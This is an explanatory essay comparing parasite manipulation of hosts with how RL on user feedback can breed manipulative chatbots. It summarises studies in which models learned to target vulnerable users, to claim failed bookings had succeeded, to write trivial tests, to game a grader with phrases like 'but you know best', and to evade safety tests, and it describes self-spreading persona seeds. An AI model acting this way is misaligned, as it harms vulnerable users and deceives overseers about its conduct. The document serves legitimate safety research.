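*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of a short horizon in a two-step task. A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, earning reward if they were valid, and then wrote a program, earning reward if it passed them. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass, such as tests that all expected the same output. The paper's alternative method optimized each step only for its own reward, and gave the first step additional credit for how useful an overseer expected it to be. The model trained this way scored lower on its own tests but much better on good tests that the researchers had held back.

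Farquhar and colleagues also proved that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary RL agent has an incentive to control them at every later step. But their agent can still have an incentive to mislead whoever judges the current step. They say their method cannot stop a chatbot from agreeing with a user's mistaken views, because that happens in a single reply. Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee that long schemes never appear, because a model can learn them from pretraining text, in which people often pursue long schemes.

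Training on retention would remove much of this protection. Retention is the share of users who come back within, say, a month. Scoring a returning user 1 and anyone else 0 would reward an answer that made the user need another and penalize one that solved the problem for good. It would give the top score to some of the most dependent users in the Claude.ai data, who consulted the chatbot compulsively, dismissed other sources of help and worried about reaching their message limit.

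User retention, like parasite transmission, is a real-world outcome that arrives late. This makes it harder to game with a single flattering reply, since a user who buys the wrong television may not come back. But retention does not measure whether returning is good for the user, just as transmission does not measure whether the host is better off. Hindsight ratings also arrive late, but they favor advice that helps the user because users give them after seeing what the advice did for them. Whether a long horizon is dangerous or useful therefore depends on what the developer measures at the end of it.

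Learning from retention would be slow, because people stop using a product for many reasons, such as its price or a competitor's offer, and whether a user stays each month provides at most 1 bit. A service with 500 million users could still collect hundreds of millions of bits a month. The model would also need some way to act on people over time, such as memory of earlier conversations or a habit, repeated in every conversation, that builds dependence. A developer who never trains directly on retention may still select for it by running several versions side by side and releasing the one that users return to most. This selection among whole models would be much slower than RL but would use the same reward.

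### Scoring manipulation, or replacing approval with tests

A developer can score replies for manipulation and subtract that score from the reward. Sharma and colleagues had a language model grade whether replies supported the user's disempowerment, and they suggest building such a signal into reward models. Unlike user approval, this score does not come from the person the reply affected.

However, the grader was noisy. Some replies received different grades for no visible reason. In other cases, replies gave identical advice, and the one that added a phrase such as "but you know best" passed. A model trained against this grader could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice. A better grader would reduce this problem, but a grader that reads one conversation at a time cannot see a dependence that builds over months, or know that a user's story about a colleague is untrue. The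 grader may also share weaknesses with the model it grades if both learned from similar text. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) mentions a related remedy that may seem promising, which is to use language models as judges to filter problematic outputs during training.

When tests replace approval, the score no longer depends on a person. Wen and colleagues also tried this, rewarding the question-answering model only for right answers and the programming model only for passing every test in the collection. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. Wrong outputs still became more convincing, but by much less than under the earlier rewards. This is the best evidence in their study that the imperfect reward, rather than RL itself, caused the misleading behaviour, although the comparison covered only 160 of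 the 250 questions.

The tested model's explanations were generally unconvincing, though, because training had rewarded only its choice of answer. Judges often said they were unsure, which is better than false confidence, but such explanations do little for a user who wants to understand an answer. If a developer then rewards explanations for being clear or persuasive, approval becomes part of the training signal again.

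Tests also have to be hard to pass without doing the work. The programming model rewarded on two simple tests learned to fool people. The one rewarded on the full set, an average of 34 tests per problem, fooled people much less, and the model that wrote its own tests made them trivial. Good tests exist mainly for code, mathematics and other work with checkable answers. On Claude.ai, the rate of disempowerment potential was lowest in software development, where a program can be run to check it, and highest in conversations about relationships, where advice has no comparable test.

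## Population size: many competing parasites and one trained model

A new trait that helps one extra worm in a thousand reach a bird may still die out, because starlings may happen to miss the few pillbugs whose worms carry it. In AI training, a behavior that earns slightly more approval can likewise lose that advantage by chance, depending on which raters see which replies. Luck matters less when more worms breed or more replies are scored.

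### How chance competes with selection

A larger population produces more new variants in each generation and weakens genetic drift, the change in gene frequencies through chance rather than differences in fitness. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, so 10,000 breeding animals carry 20,000 copies, and the next generation's copies are roughly a random draw from these. If half the copies are of one variant, chance alone typically shifts that share by √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20,000), or 0.35 percentage points, in a generation. Among 100 breeding animals, the typical shift is 3.5 points.

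Real populations undergo more genetic drift than expected from their headcount, because their numbers fluctuate and a few individuals may leave most of the offspring. Biologists therefore use the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. If a population has 100,000 breeding worms in nine generations out of ten but only 1,000 in the tenth, its Ne is about 9,200, because most of the drift happens in the small generation.

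Selection can reliably favour a variant only if its advantage, s, exceeds about 1/(2Ne), where Ne is the effective population size. At an Ne of 10,000, the threshold is 0.00005, or one extra surviving offspring in 20,000. If a variant with this advantage starts at half of all copies, selection raises its share by about 0.00125 percentage points per generation, while chance typically shifts it by 0.35 points in either direction. Selection's small gains add up while random shifts partly cancel, so the two effects would be equal after about 80,000 generations. But chance alone usually removes one of the two variants within about 28,000. With ten times the advantage, the effects are equal after 800 generations, and the favoured variant nearly always replaces the other.

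For a new mutation, which starts as a single copy, the standard formula for the chance of taking over the whole population is (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4·Ne·s)). With an Ne of 10,000 it gives:

| Advantage per gene copy | Chance of taking over | Compared with a mutation that makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| −0.00005 (slightly harmful) | 0.0016% | 0.3 times |
| 0 | 0.005% | 1 |
| 0.000005 | 0.0055% | 1.1 times |
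| 0.00005 | 0.012% | 2.3 times |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 40 times |
| 0.01 | 2% | about 400 times |

Even a new mutation that gives a worm a 1% advantage dies out 98 times out of 100. If one breeding worm in a hundred million carried a particular new mutation with that advantage, it would appear once in 10,000 generations in a population of 10,000, and it would take about 500,000 generations, on average, before one took hold. A population ten times larger would need a tenth of the time.

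In Moore's starling test, a worm with the trait was about 1.6 times as successful as one without it. With an advantage that large, drift matters only while the variant is rare. Drift is a bigger obstacle for the small improvements from which a complex effect on a host has to be built. It may also have obscured the results of the experiment in which Hafer-Hahmann bred copepods for resistance. Each population started with so few animals that its effective size (Ne) was at most 24, and chance could easily have outweighed any advantage below about 2%.

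### How many replies reveal a small advantage

An ordinary training run adjusts one set of weights rather than a population of models, and the variety comes from the many replies those weights can produce. Each reply's score is partly luck, since a rater may be tired or the prompt unusually easy. The average of n scores typically differs from its true value by about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single score, so scoring four times as many replies halves the typical error.

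Take two habits, say a confident tone and a cautious one, and suppose the confident tone earns 0.01 more on average. Scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, as they do when the model passes or fails equally often. The measured difference between two averages of n scores each has a standard error of

0.5 × √(2/n).

The true difference of 0.01 is twice this error when n is 20,000, or 40,000 scored replies in total. A conventional significance test would need about 39,000 replies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An advantage of 0.1 would reach two standard errors with only 200 of each.

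The same arithmetic limits how reliably training's small adjustments to the weights favour the better-scoring habit, even though training doesn't run a significance test. In the run of a million episodes assumed earlier, with each tone in half of the replies, the advantage of 0.01 would be ten times the standard error. A habit that appears in one reply in 1,000 would get only 1,000 scores, and the standard error would be about 0.016, larger than the advantage. Chance could then make the habit rarer before training had enough examples to favour it, much as a new mutation can disappear while only a few worms carry it.

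Doubling the effective population size (Ne) halves the smallest fitness advantage that selection can act on, whereas halving the smallest detectable difference in reward takes four times as many replies. Increasing population size has the larger effect because drift also takes longer to eliminate a variant in a larger population. Selection therefore has more generations to act, while a training run ends when the developer stops it. However, a developer can pay for more replies, and a worm lineage cannot enlarge itself to make selection more precise.

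Training on more replies does not remove chance errors in the reward model, because those errors are the same in every episode. Suppose people are indifferent to some phrase, and it distinguishes the two replies in 100 of the raters' choices. Nearly one time in five, at least 55 of those choices will favour the phrase by luck. A reward model fitted exactly to a 55–45 split would score the phrase 0.2 higher, and with β at 0.1, training to the optimum would multiply its odds by about seven. A longer run would only get closer to this mistaken optimum. The error resembles genetic drift, except that it happens once, when the developer collects the choices. It usually produces a harmless quirk, since a random error is as likely to favour plain speech as flattery. Collecting a second set of choices from other raters would expose it, but would not expose a weakness that both groups share.

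### One set of weights for every user

Worms that manipulate their hosts strongly live alongside worms that hardly do so, and their shares can change from year to year. A company's main chatbot usually has no such competitors within the company. Suppose a manipulative habit has a 10% chance of arising in any one lineage. Among 1,000 independent lineages, the number with the habit would almost always be close to 100. With a single model, there is a 10% chance that every user meets the habit and a 90% chance that none does. The average exposure is the same, but if the single model has the habit, ten times as many users meet it.

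The GPT-4o update reached so many people within days because the copies that served different users had identical weights. All of them had the same tendency to flatter, though it probably showed differently depending on the prompt and on what ChatGPT remembered about the user. Identical copies also make correction easier, because a fault found by testing one copy is present in all of them.

Training can also remove variety that a population would keep. If RL leads a model to flatter in 999 replies out of 1,000, training has few frank replies to reinforce, even after the developer corrects the reward. In a population, frank variants might survive in another lineage. A developer with one model can instead go back to an earlier copy of the weights.

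Other companies' models are rivals in a sense, but they are not 1,000 independent lineages. Their developers use much of the same internet text and may hire similar raters, so the same fault could arise in several models. Flattery is a likely example, since raters everywhere probably like it.

### Two tapeworms in one copepod

Because parasites are separate individuals, their interests in a shared host can also conflict. A tapeworm too young to infect a fish needs its copepod to stay alive, while an older one in the same copepod needs a fish to eat the copepod. Hafer and Milinski set up this conflict in the 2015 experiments described earlier. They exposed copepods to worm larvae on day 0, day 7 or both. When a copepod received more than one worm, the worms came from different families. Of 1,992 copepods in two experiments, only about 260 ended up with exactly the intended infection or served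 as uninfected controls.

Once two worms of the same age could both infect a fish, they made the copepod more active than a single worm did. Two young worms did not make it any less active than one did. Copepods with one old and one young worm behaved like hosts that carried only the old worm, and from day 13 to day 17 they were clearly more active than hosts that carried only a young one. If each worm had kept the effect it had alone, the activity of these copepods should have been somewhere between that of the two single-worm groups.

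Older worms are larger, so size might have explained the outcome. In the second experiment, Hafer and Milinski therefore gave some copepods an old worm and two young worms that together had about the same volume as the old one. The old worm still prevailed. They conclude that it actively suppresses its competitors' manipulation, which they call sabotage.

The groups were small, with 18 copepods in the mixed group of the first experiment, so a weak influence of the young worm could have gone unnoticed. The old worm also only cancelled the young worm's calming effect, since alone it just brought its host back to normal activity. The result is still surprising, because an early attack by a fish would kill the young worm, whereas the old worm could still succeed after a delay. Double infections are rare in copepods, which may explain why young worms have not evolved resistance to sabotage.

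In a conversation with one chatbot, no second party has an opposing interest in the user. The user could add one by asking a rival company's model for its opinion. But if both models learned from human approval, they may be more like the two tapeworms of the same age than the mismatched pair, since both would gain from agreeing with the user.

### Selection among candidate models

Developers also select among whole models, which resembles Darwinian selection more closely than RL does. They may train several candidates with different data or reward weights, compare them, release one and build the next generation from it, so the candidates vary and only the chosen one has descendants. Choosing one of ten candidates provides at most log2(10), or about 3.3 bits of information.

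Chance plays a large role in selection when there are so few candidates. Suppose ten equally good models each go to 10,000 users, and each user has a 60% chance of giving a thumbs-up. The measured rates will differ by luck, and the highest will typically be about 0.75 percentage points above the average, so a developer who picks that model for its higher rate is selecting on noise.

When the candidates really differ, choosing among them can favour traits nobody measured. The best of ten candidates is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on whatever the developer compares. If the developer compares approval, and approval has a correlation of 0.5 with flattery across candidates, the winner will be about 0.77 standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate. If each new batch varies around the previous winner to the same extent, five rounds increase flattery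 by almost four standard deviations. This can happen without any single round looking alarming, and even if the developer never uses approval as a reward in RL. OpenAI's release decision of April 2025, which rested partly on favourable A/B tests, was a small example of this.

These figures are invented, and developers compare candidates on many tests besides approval, which weakens the pull towards any one trait.

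### Personas that spread between users

In all the processes described so far, the developer decides what gets copied. Some chatbot text instead spreads when users post it and other users paste it into their own conversations. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez, an independent AI safety researcher, went through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. She describes "Spiral Personas", chatbot personas that claimed to have awakened, talked obsessively about spirals and consciousness, and got users to promote them.

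Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few over the next months, and a sudden rise at the start of April, nearly always among users of GPT-4o. The rise came before the sycophantic release of late April, so she suspects that an update on 27 March caused it instead. A typical user first announced that their AI had awakened, then posted long manifestos it had written, and later let it write almost all their comments. Many published "seeds", short prompts meant to call up a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, or "spores", files that preserve a particular persona so it can continue elsewhere. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and about half worked.

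Her evidence is mainly what people chose to post in public, and she saw few full transcripts. The posts leave out users who kept such a persona to themselves and those who tried a seed and got bored, so they cannot show how often a seed succeeds or how the typical user fares. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses users' own chat logs, and belief in a sentient AI recurs in its cases too. In one case, the user brought articles and the views of acquaintances as counterevidence, and the chatbot dismissed them. But these logs come from people with delusions, so they also leave out ordinary users.

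Lopez later estimated about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*, which calls the number uncertain. That would be about one case for every 50,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users that spring.

We can't tell from a count of cases whether the personas were spreading. Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case causes. A total of 10,000 personas could mean that 9,000 arose on their own and each case led to 0.1 others, or that 1,000 arose on their own and each case led to 0.9 others. A pattern grows by itself only if the reproduction number exceeds 1. Otherwise, cases multiply because something else keeps producing new ones, and a change to GPT-4o could have done that.

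The evidence for transmission is mixed. Lopez found that users in the transcripts she did see had often started from a seed, which supports it. But users were upset to find that others had the same supposedly private insights, so she thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases. SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi*, a Czech summary of a feature in The Verge, reports that many of the accounts had practically no readers. It also reports that almost any model can be led into this state, including a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before the earliest case Lopez knows of. That model cannot have learned the pattern from Spiral posts.

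One reader of Lopez's post objected to the word "parasitic", arguing that users who believe they are helping a trapped, sentient being spread the texts out of misguided altruism. Lopez replied that a host's consent or good motives do not settle whether something behaves as a parasite, since an ant infected by a fungus might feel happy too. Both can be right, since people may spread a pattern because they believe its claims and still lose time, friendships or sanity as a result.

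### What counts as the parasite

If personas are parasites, something has to copy itself, vary and compete. *Persona Parasitology* (Douglas, 2026) argues that the copying unit is the underlying pattern of text, which can live in models and in people. The persona is a symptom the pattern produces in a model, as a cough is of a virus. A persona can therefore be sincerely friendly even if selection has favoured its underlying pattern for spreading aggressively.

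Biological parasites tend to specialise in one way of reaching new hosts, and the route affects how much harm they do. Douglas applied this to four routes. A persona that depends on a long relationship with one user should do less harm, because it needs that user to keep functioning. One that gets users to post widely can do more harm, as long as they keep posting. Text that spreads through the training data of later models only has to be uploaded once, and text that passes directly between AI systems does not need a healthy human at all. Douglas therefore predicted that distinct strains would develop for different routes or platforms. He said that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection, and that if single personas used several routes at once, parasitology would be a less useful guide.

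He lists four ways in which the comparison might fail:

- Text patterns can mix freely, whereas parasites can exchange genes only within limits. Mixing could speed up adaptation but also prevent stable strains from forming.
- Parasites do not plan, but language models do something like reasoning, so a pattern that tells a model to try different approaches could improve faster than blind selection allows.
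- Developers replace models every few months, which leaves a pattern little time to adapt to its host. This might favour patterns that work in any model, or simply kill many of them off.
- People control the training, the models' behaviour and the platforms, so they can change the environment in which the patterns evolve.

A commenter on Douglas's post argues instead that training on engagement or approval rewarded GPT-4o for vaguely spiritual talk with users who liked it, and that the seeds and spores were mostly decoration. The commenter's main evidence is that new cases seemed to stop appearing at scale once GPT-4o was gone. Another reader objects that developers copy weights without errors, so selection has no variation to act on. That is true of the weights, but Douglas treats text as the unit that gets copied, and text changes whenever a user or a model rewrites it.

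Some of the evidence fits the rival explanation. Lopez noticed a clear drop in activity in August 2025, when OpenAI first retired GPT-4o, although it brought the model back within days. SMARTmania reports that many Spiral accounts went quiet when GPT-4o left ChatGPT for good in February 2026, but that Lopez thinks about half are still active. Those accounts might run on other models, or their owners might have kept the habit. Douglas's point about short-lived models would also predict a decline after one model was removed, so the decline doesn't favor either explanation. The number of entirely new cases on other models would be more informative, but nobody seems to have published it.

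### Texts that researchers bred to spread

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, deliberately used a population of competing texts. They had a language model rewrite a pool of prompts over successive generations and scored each prompt by how well its message spread among AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with some independence. Six agents shared a programming project. One received the prompt and could only send messages to the others, which counted as infected if the notes they kept for themselves ended up clearly advocating the message.

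A harmful message about AI supremacy took hold in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless messages, such as a love of whales, spread more widely. When the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass the message on, few agents adopted it because the message usually failed at the second step. A short warning in an agent's instructions made that agent almost immune.

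The themes of consciousness, persistence, echoes and resonance kept recurring in the bred texts, largely regardless of their message. This resembles the vocabulary of the Spiral Personas. It is also relevant to Douglas's prediction that features useful for spreading would persist while symbols such as spirals would drift. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that models may associate these themes with the spread of ideas. If so, similar personas could appear repeatedly without descending from one another. The themes may also partly reflect the habits of the one language model that rewrote the texts. Because the agents were not people, the experiment cannot show whether the same texts would persuade human users.

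It does show that a text can improve at spreading when someone measures its spread and keeps the best versions. On Reddit no one does this, and most seeds probably reach few readers. If 50 seeds accounted for nearly all the copying, the effective population would be about 50, and drift would outweigh any advantage below roughly 2%. The threshold would be about 1% for animals, which carry two copies of each gene, but each text has only one copy. Douglas similarly warns that strains may take longer to appear if cases remain sparse.

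By October 2026 no direct test of his prediction appears to have been published. Press accounts from August describe the same vocabulary and goals across different companies' models, which is slight evidence against separate strains, but these accounts mostly cover 2025. A proper test would collect seeds and personas from Reddit, Discord and private logs in both years and have judges sort them without knowing the source. It would also try each seed on users of every platform, since specialised strains should work best on the platform they came from.

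## Target diversity: few host species and many kinds of people

A parasite may change behaviour in one host species but not in a close relative. Biologists call how narrow a parasite's range of hosts is its host specificity. The range of hosts a parasite can manipulate can be narrower than the range it can infect, because it has to act on the animal's nervous system in the right way as well as survive inside the animal.

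Fungi of the genus *Ophiocordyceps* infect foraging ants. Two or three weeks later, an infected ant leaves its nest, climbs a plant and locks its jaws onto a twig or leaf. It dies there, and the fungus grows out of its body and releases spores. For *Species-specific ant brain manipulation by a specialized fungal parasite*, de Bekker, Quevillon and colleagues (2014) marked 264 fungus-killed ants at one site in South Carolina, and nearly all belonged to two species of carpenter ant. A third carpenter ant is common in the region, but they never found an infected one in 1,750 hours of searching. They also injected fungal cells into 30 workers of each species to bypass the ants' outer shell. Infected ants of all three species died at similar rates, but only the two natural hosts bit twigs before dying, and only their bodies sprouted fungus.

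The researchers also grew the fungus in dishes beside living brains from these three ant species and a more distantly related one. Depending on the species, 69% to 85% of the chemical signals that rose significantly beside its brain did not rise significantly beside any of the others. The fungus therefore responds differently to different species, but its response to the third carpenter ant did not produce biting. Nobody yet knows which of the compounds, if any, cause the bite.

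Thorny-headed worms can be just as selective. *Gammarus pulex*, a small crustacean in the French river Ouche, normally avoids light but seeks it when infected with a worm that needs to reach a fish. *Differential influence of Pomphorhynchus laevis (Acanthocephala) on the behaviour* (2000) reports that the same worm had no such effect on *Gammarus roeseli*, which had recently colonised the river. The worm may lack the means to manipulate *G. roeseli*, or the invasion may have favoured resistant individuals.

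A parasite's host specificity can also differ between stages of its life cycle. According to *How cunning is the puppet-master?*, the tapeworm *S. solidus* can infect many copepod and bird species, but its fish stage lives only in the three-spined stickleback. *Evaluating the tradeoffs of a generalist parasitoid fungus, Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* treats one *Ophiocordyceps* fungus as a generalist that uses several ant species in the same area, so not every fungus in the genus is confined to one or two ant species.

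Suppose a worm lives in two host species and releases a substance that makes it 1.6 times as likely to be transmitted from species A. In species B the substance has no benefit, and the energy needed to make it lowers transmission by 10%. If 30% of the worms live in A, the substance raises average transmission to 1.11 times its level without the substance, and the trait spreads. If only 10% live in A, the average is 0.97 times that level and the trait disappears. The trait breaks even when one in seven worms lives in A.

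A worm that released the substance only in species A would gain in both cases, but a mutation would first have to tie the release to some chemical difference between the hosts. Parasites have rules of this kind. The tapeworm's effect on its copepod changes with the worm's age, and some infected hosts expose themselves mainly to predators that suit the parasite. Each of these rules had to evolve separately.

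### A rule that depends on the user

A language model needs no new sensor to treat users differently, because its reply depends on everything in its input, including the user's words. The same weights can produce flattering replies to one person and blunt replies to another. Training can therefore reinforce a rule that produces a certain kind of reply only when the input contains certain cues.

Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, meaning they give +1 to a reply that harms them, such as one that encourages them to gamble. Everyone else gives such a reply −1, and everyone gives an honest reply 0.

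| Rule | Score from vulnerable users (2%) | Score from other users (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful to everyone | +1 | −1 | −0.96 |
| Harmful to vulnerable users only | +1 | 0 | +0.02 |

Training would remove the uniform harmful rule and reinforce the conditional one. A developer who looked only at average approval would see what looked like a small improvement of 0.02. In a service with 500 million users, the vulnerable 2% are 10 million people.

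The incentive is strong even though the average is small. With β at 0.1 and cues that identify vulnerable users perfectly, the optimum multiplies the odds of a harmful reply to them by e^10, or about 22,000. A model that originally gave such a reply once in 1,000 attempts would end up giving it to vulnerable users about 96% of the time and to other users about once in 22 million replies.

The averages show which rule scores best, but training may not find it. Early in training, the model rarely gives harmful replies and does so at the same rate for both groups, so other users punish 49 of them for every one that a vulnerable user rewards. If the weights barely distinguished the two groups then, the punishments could eliminate harmful replies for everyone before the model learned the rule.

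The model also has to be fairly sure that a user is vulnerable, because with these scores a harmful reply raises its expected score only if the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the model needs a cue more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among others, or about 5.6 bits of evidence. A cue ten times as common raises the probability to only 17%, but two independent cues of that strength raise it to 67%. A longer conversation can therefore provide enough evidence for targeting when a single message would not.

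*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites work in which models inferred sensitive attributes from people's text and personality traits from their chats. In *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors* (2025), most of the models tested could infer traits such as age and education, and they adjusted the values expressed in their answers to match, even when the only clues were in earlier dialogue.

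Whether a model builds an internal picture of its user is less clear. In 2024 Chen and colleagues read users' age, gender, education and economic status from the internal activity of a chatbot model, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that simple counts of words and letter sequences, without a language model, reached 0.92 to 0.98 on the same conversations. The original result therefore neither shows that the model had a picture of its user nor rules one out. A language model also wrote those conversations, role-playing the users, and its style supplied part of the signal. Targeting does not require an internal picture, however, because a rule triggered by wording is enough when the wording alone reveals a trait.

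### Training on simulated users

Williams and Carroll tested in 2024 whether training on user feedback produces such rules. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
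|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk: a user describes a problem such as gambling or drinking | Support for the habit | To encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Booking-assistance: a booking tool fails, unseen by the user | Hearing nothing about an error | To claim success, change the subject or talk the user out of booking |
| Action-advice: a user wonders whether to try something risky | Going ahead, which always turned out well at first | To play down the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
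| Political-questions: a user asks about a disputed issue | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

A language model also stood in for the users. It received a description of what the user wanted and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers collected 160 conversations per environment and treated the highest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits thumbs data because it learns from replies individually marked good or bad. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

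Before training, the model behaved acceptably in almost all conversations, except for some involving risky actions. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. The same happened with three versions of another model, Gemma-2, the largest with 27 billion weights.

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. For therapy-talk, the researchers also mixed vulnerable users with users who preferred sound advice. Notes placed before each conversation described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in them while giving the rest appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that the effect weakened as the share of vulnerable users shrank.

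The word "gullible" in the notes is an easy cue, so the researchers tested other cues in runs where half the users were vulnerable. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the others, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with "gullible". The researchers suggest that a safety-trained model takes extra care with someone described as gullible and so is less likely to try harmful replies. When there were no notes and the users' messages differed only subtly, the model struggled to tell the two groups apart after one message but managed after two.

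In the hardest version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they answered. By the end, it gave harmful replies to 75% of the vulnerable users and 20% of the others. Under the scores in the earlier table, this behavior would average +0.275 if half the users were vulnerable, but −0.18 if only 2% were. The model would have to be much more selective to get a positive average with so few vulnerable users. The 2% result therefore shows that a model can target vulnerable users when the input states their weakness outright, but we don't know whether it could find so few people from conversation alone.

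### Tests and safeguards that missed the behaviour

Williams and Carroll ran their trained models through two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Even the models trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored about the same as before training, and the therapy-talk model trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference. A general test is unlikely to contain the cue that triggers the behaviour. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 1,000 real conversations would include about 20 with vulnerable users, but a set of quiz questions and poems for review might include none.

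The researchers tried two kinds of safeguard, and each helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, but it improved scores on the published tests, which might falsely reassure a developer. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training worked better overall, but in booking-assistance the trained model then tried to steer users away from booking in subtler ways instead of lying about bookings.

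They also asked a model trained with 10% vulnerable users to write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and more rarely mentioned keeping control over the person. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply. The prompt also repeatedly asked for the model's deepest motive, which may have made its answers more dramatic. These texts are therefore weak evidence of planning, but they do show that training can change a model's explanations along with its advice, which makes manipulation harder to catch by reading the explanations.

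The researchers tried rewarding up to ten steps of a conversation together, but training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than rewarding one or two steps. They attribute this to their method, so it is unclear whether a better one would teach slow manipulation.

No real people took part in the training, because the researchers thought that repeatedly releasing such models to the public would be costly and possibly unethical. They also designed the feedback to be exploitable, and some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. Llama-3-8B-Instruct played most of the users as well as the chatbot, so some tactics may work on that model and not on people. The researchers set out to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came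 from some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This fits their result but doesn't establish that the training caused the chatbots' behaviour.

### A partial replication in 2026

Williams and Carroll published the study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Its models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so it matters whether the result holds elsewhere. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four settings, omitting booking assistance, and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Half the simulated users were vulnerable. Another language model graded how harmful each reply was, and the main measure was the gap in harmfulness between replies to vulnerable users and replies to others. Three people graded 150 of the replies and agreed with the language model about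 as well as with one another.

Some models learned to treat vulnerable users worse, but the effect of model size depended on the setting. Larger models showed smaller gaps in treatment in therapy-talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and gap) but larger gaps in action-advice (0.81) and political-questions (0.72). To find out why, the researchers changed action-advice step by step to resemble therapy-talk. Casting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The pattern came close to the one in therapy-talk only when they also described the user's vulnerability openly and removed differences in writing style between vulnerable and other users.

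They conclude that larger models respond more cautiously when someone says openly that they are vulnerable, but are also better at detecting and exploiting a validation-seeking tone. If this held for much larger models, the most capable chatbots would be safest with users who state their weakness and riskiest with users whose weakness shows only in how they write, as in most ordinary chats. However, the study tested models only up to 14 billion weights, and the researchers say it is an open question whether the finding extends to leading models.

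Safety training mattered too. Two 7-billion-weight models without it became about as harmful in therapy-talk as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harm. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the protection partly to their training method, which generates only five replies to each prompt and learns from the differences in their scores. Their whole run contained 3,000 replies, and a model that gave a harmful reply once in 1,000 would have produced about three for training to reinforce. KTO, as Williams and Carroll used it, picks the best of 160 conversations in every round, so even an unlikely harmful reply can enter the training data if it scores well.

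Sycophancy scores from before training predicted harm well in action-advice (a correlation of −0.87, where higher scores mean less sycophancy) but not in therapy-talk. Most other safety tests predicted little. The gaps the models showed before training also predicted little, since several Qwen models started with no gap and ended far apart.

This replication confirms that training on simulated feedback can produce selective harm in models from several developers, though safety-trained models sometimes resist. It did not include a population with only 2% vulnerable users. A language model again simulated the users, and its ratings agreed poorly with those of a second model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with human participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on public policy, finance and health. These experiments measure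 how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change, but they do not test what a model would learn if those people's reactions were its reward.

### Raters whom the model cannot identify

The difference between raters and users matters most here, because a rater usually judges a reply to a prompt that someone else wrote, and the model's input contains nothing about the rater. If a tactic worked on 2% of raters and the other 98% punished it, the model could not tell when it was writing for one of the 2%. It could only follow the uniform rule, at −0.96, so training would remove the behaviour. Paid raters therefore protect against tactics that work on a few people, but not against those that work on most, such as the convincing wrong answers that fooled hurried judges in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

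The protection weakens if raters chat with the model themselves, as some developers have asked them to do, because each rater's messages reveal something about that person. It also depends on raters judging from their own point of view. A rater who imagines what an anxious user would like may reward reassurance that the rater would dislike in a reply to their own question. Because the anxiety is visible in the prompt, the model could learn to reassure users who seem anxious.

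Williams and Carroll argue from this that gaming raters must be strictly harder than gaming users, so the results of Wen and colleagues probably understate what users would face. That seems right as far as targeting goes, but users also learn things that raters do not. A user who is wrongly told that a flight is booked will find out at the airport, while a rater who approved that reply never will. This helps only if users give their ratings afterwards, as in the shopping experiment of Liang and colleagues.

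### Memory and personalisation

A chatbot's memory is a store of notes from earlier conversations that the service adds to the model's input. The notes in the therapy-talk experiment imitated this feature. Without memory, the model has to gather its 5.6 bits of evidence within a single conversation, whereas a one-line note that the user has asked for reassurance every night for a month may supply that evidence before the user types anything.

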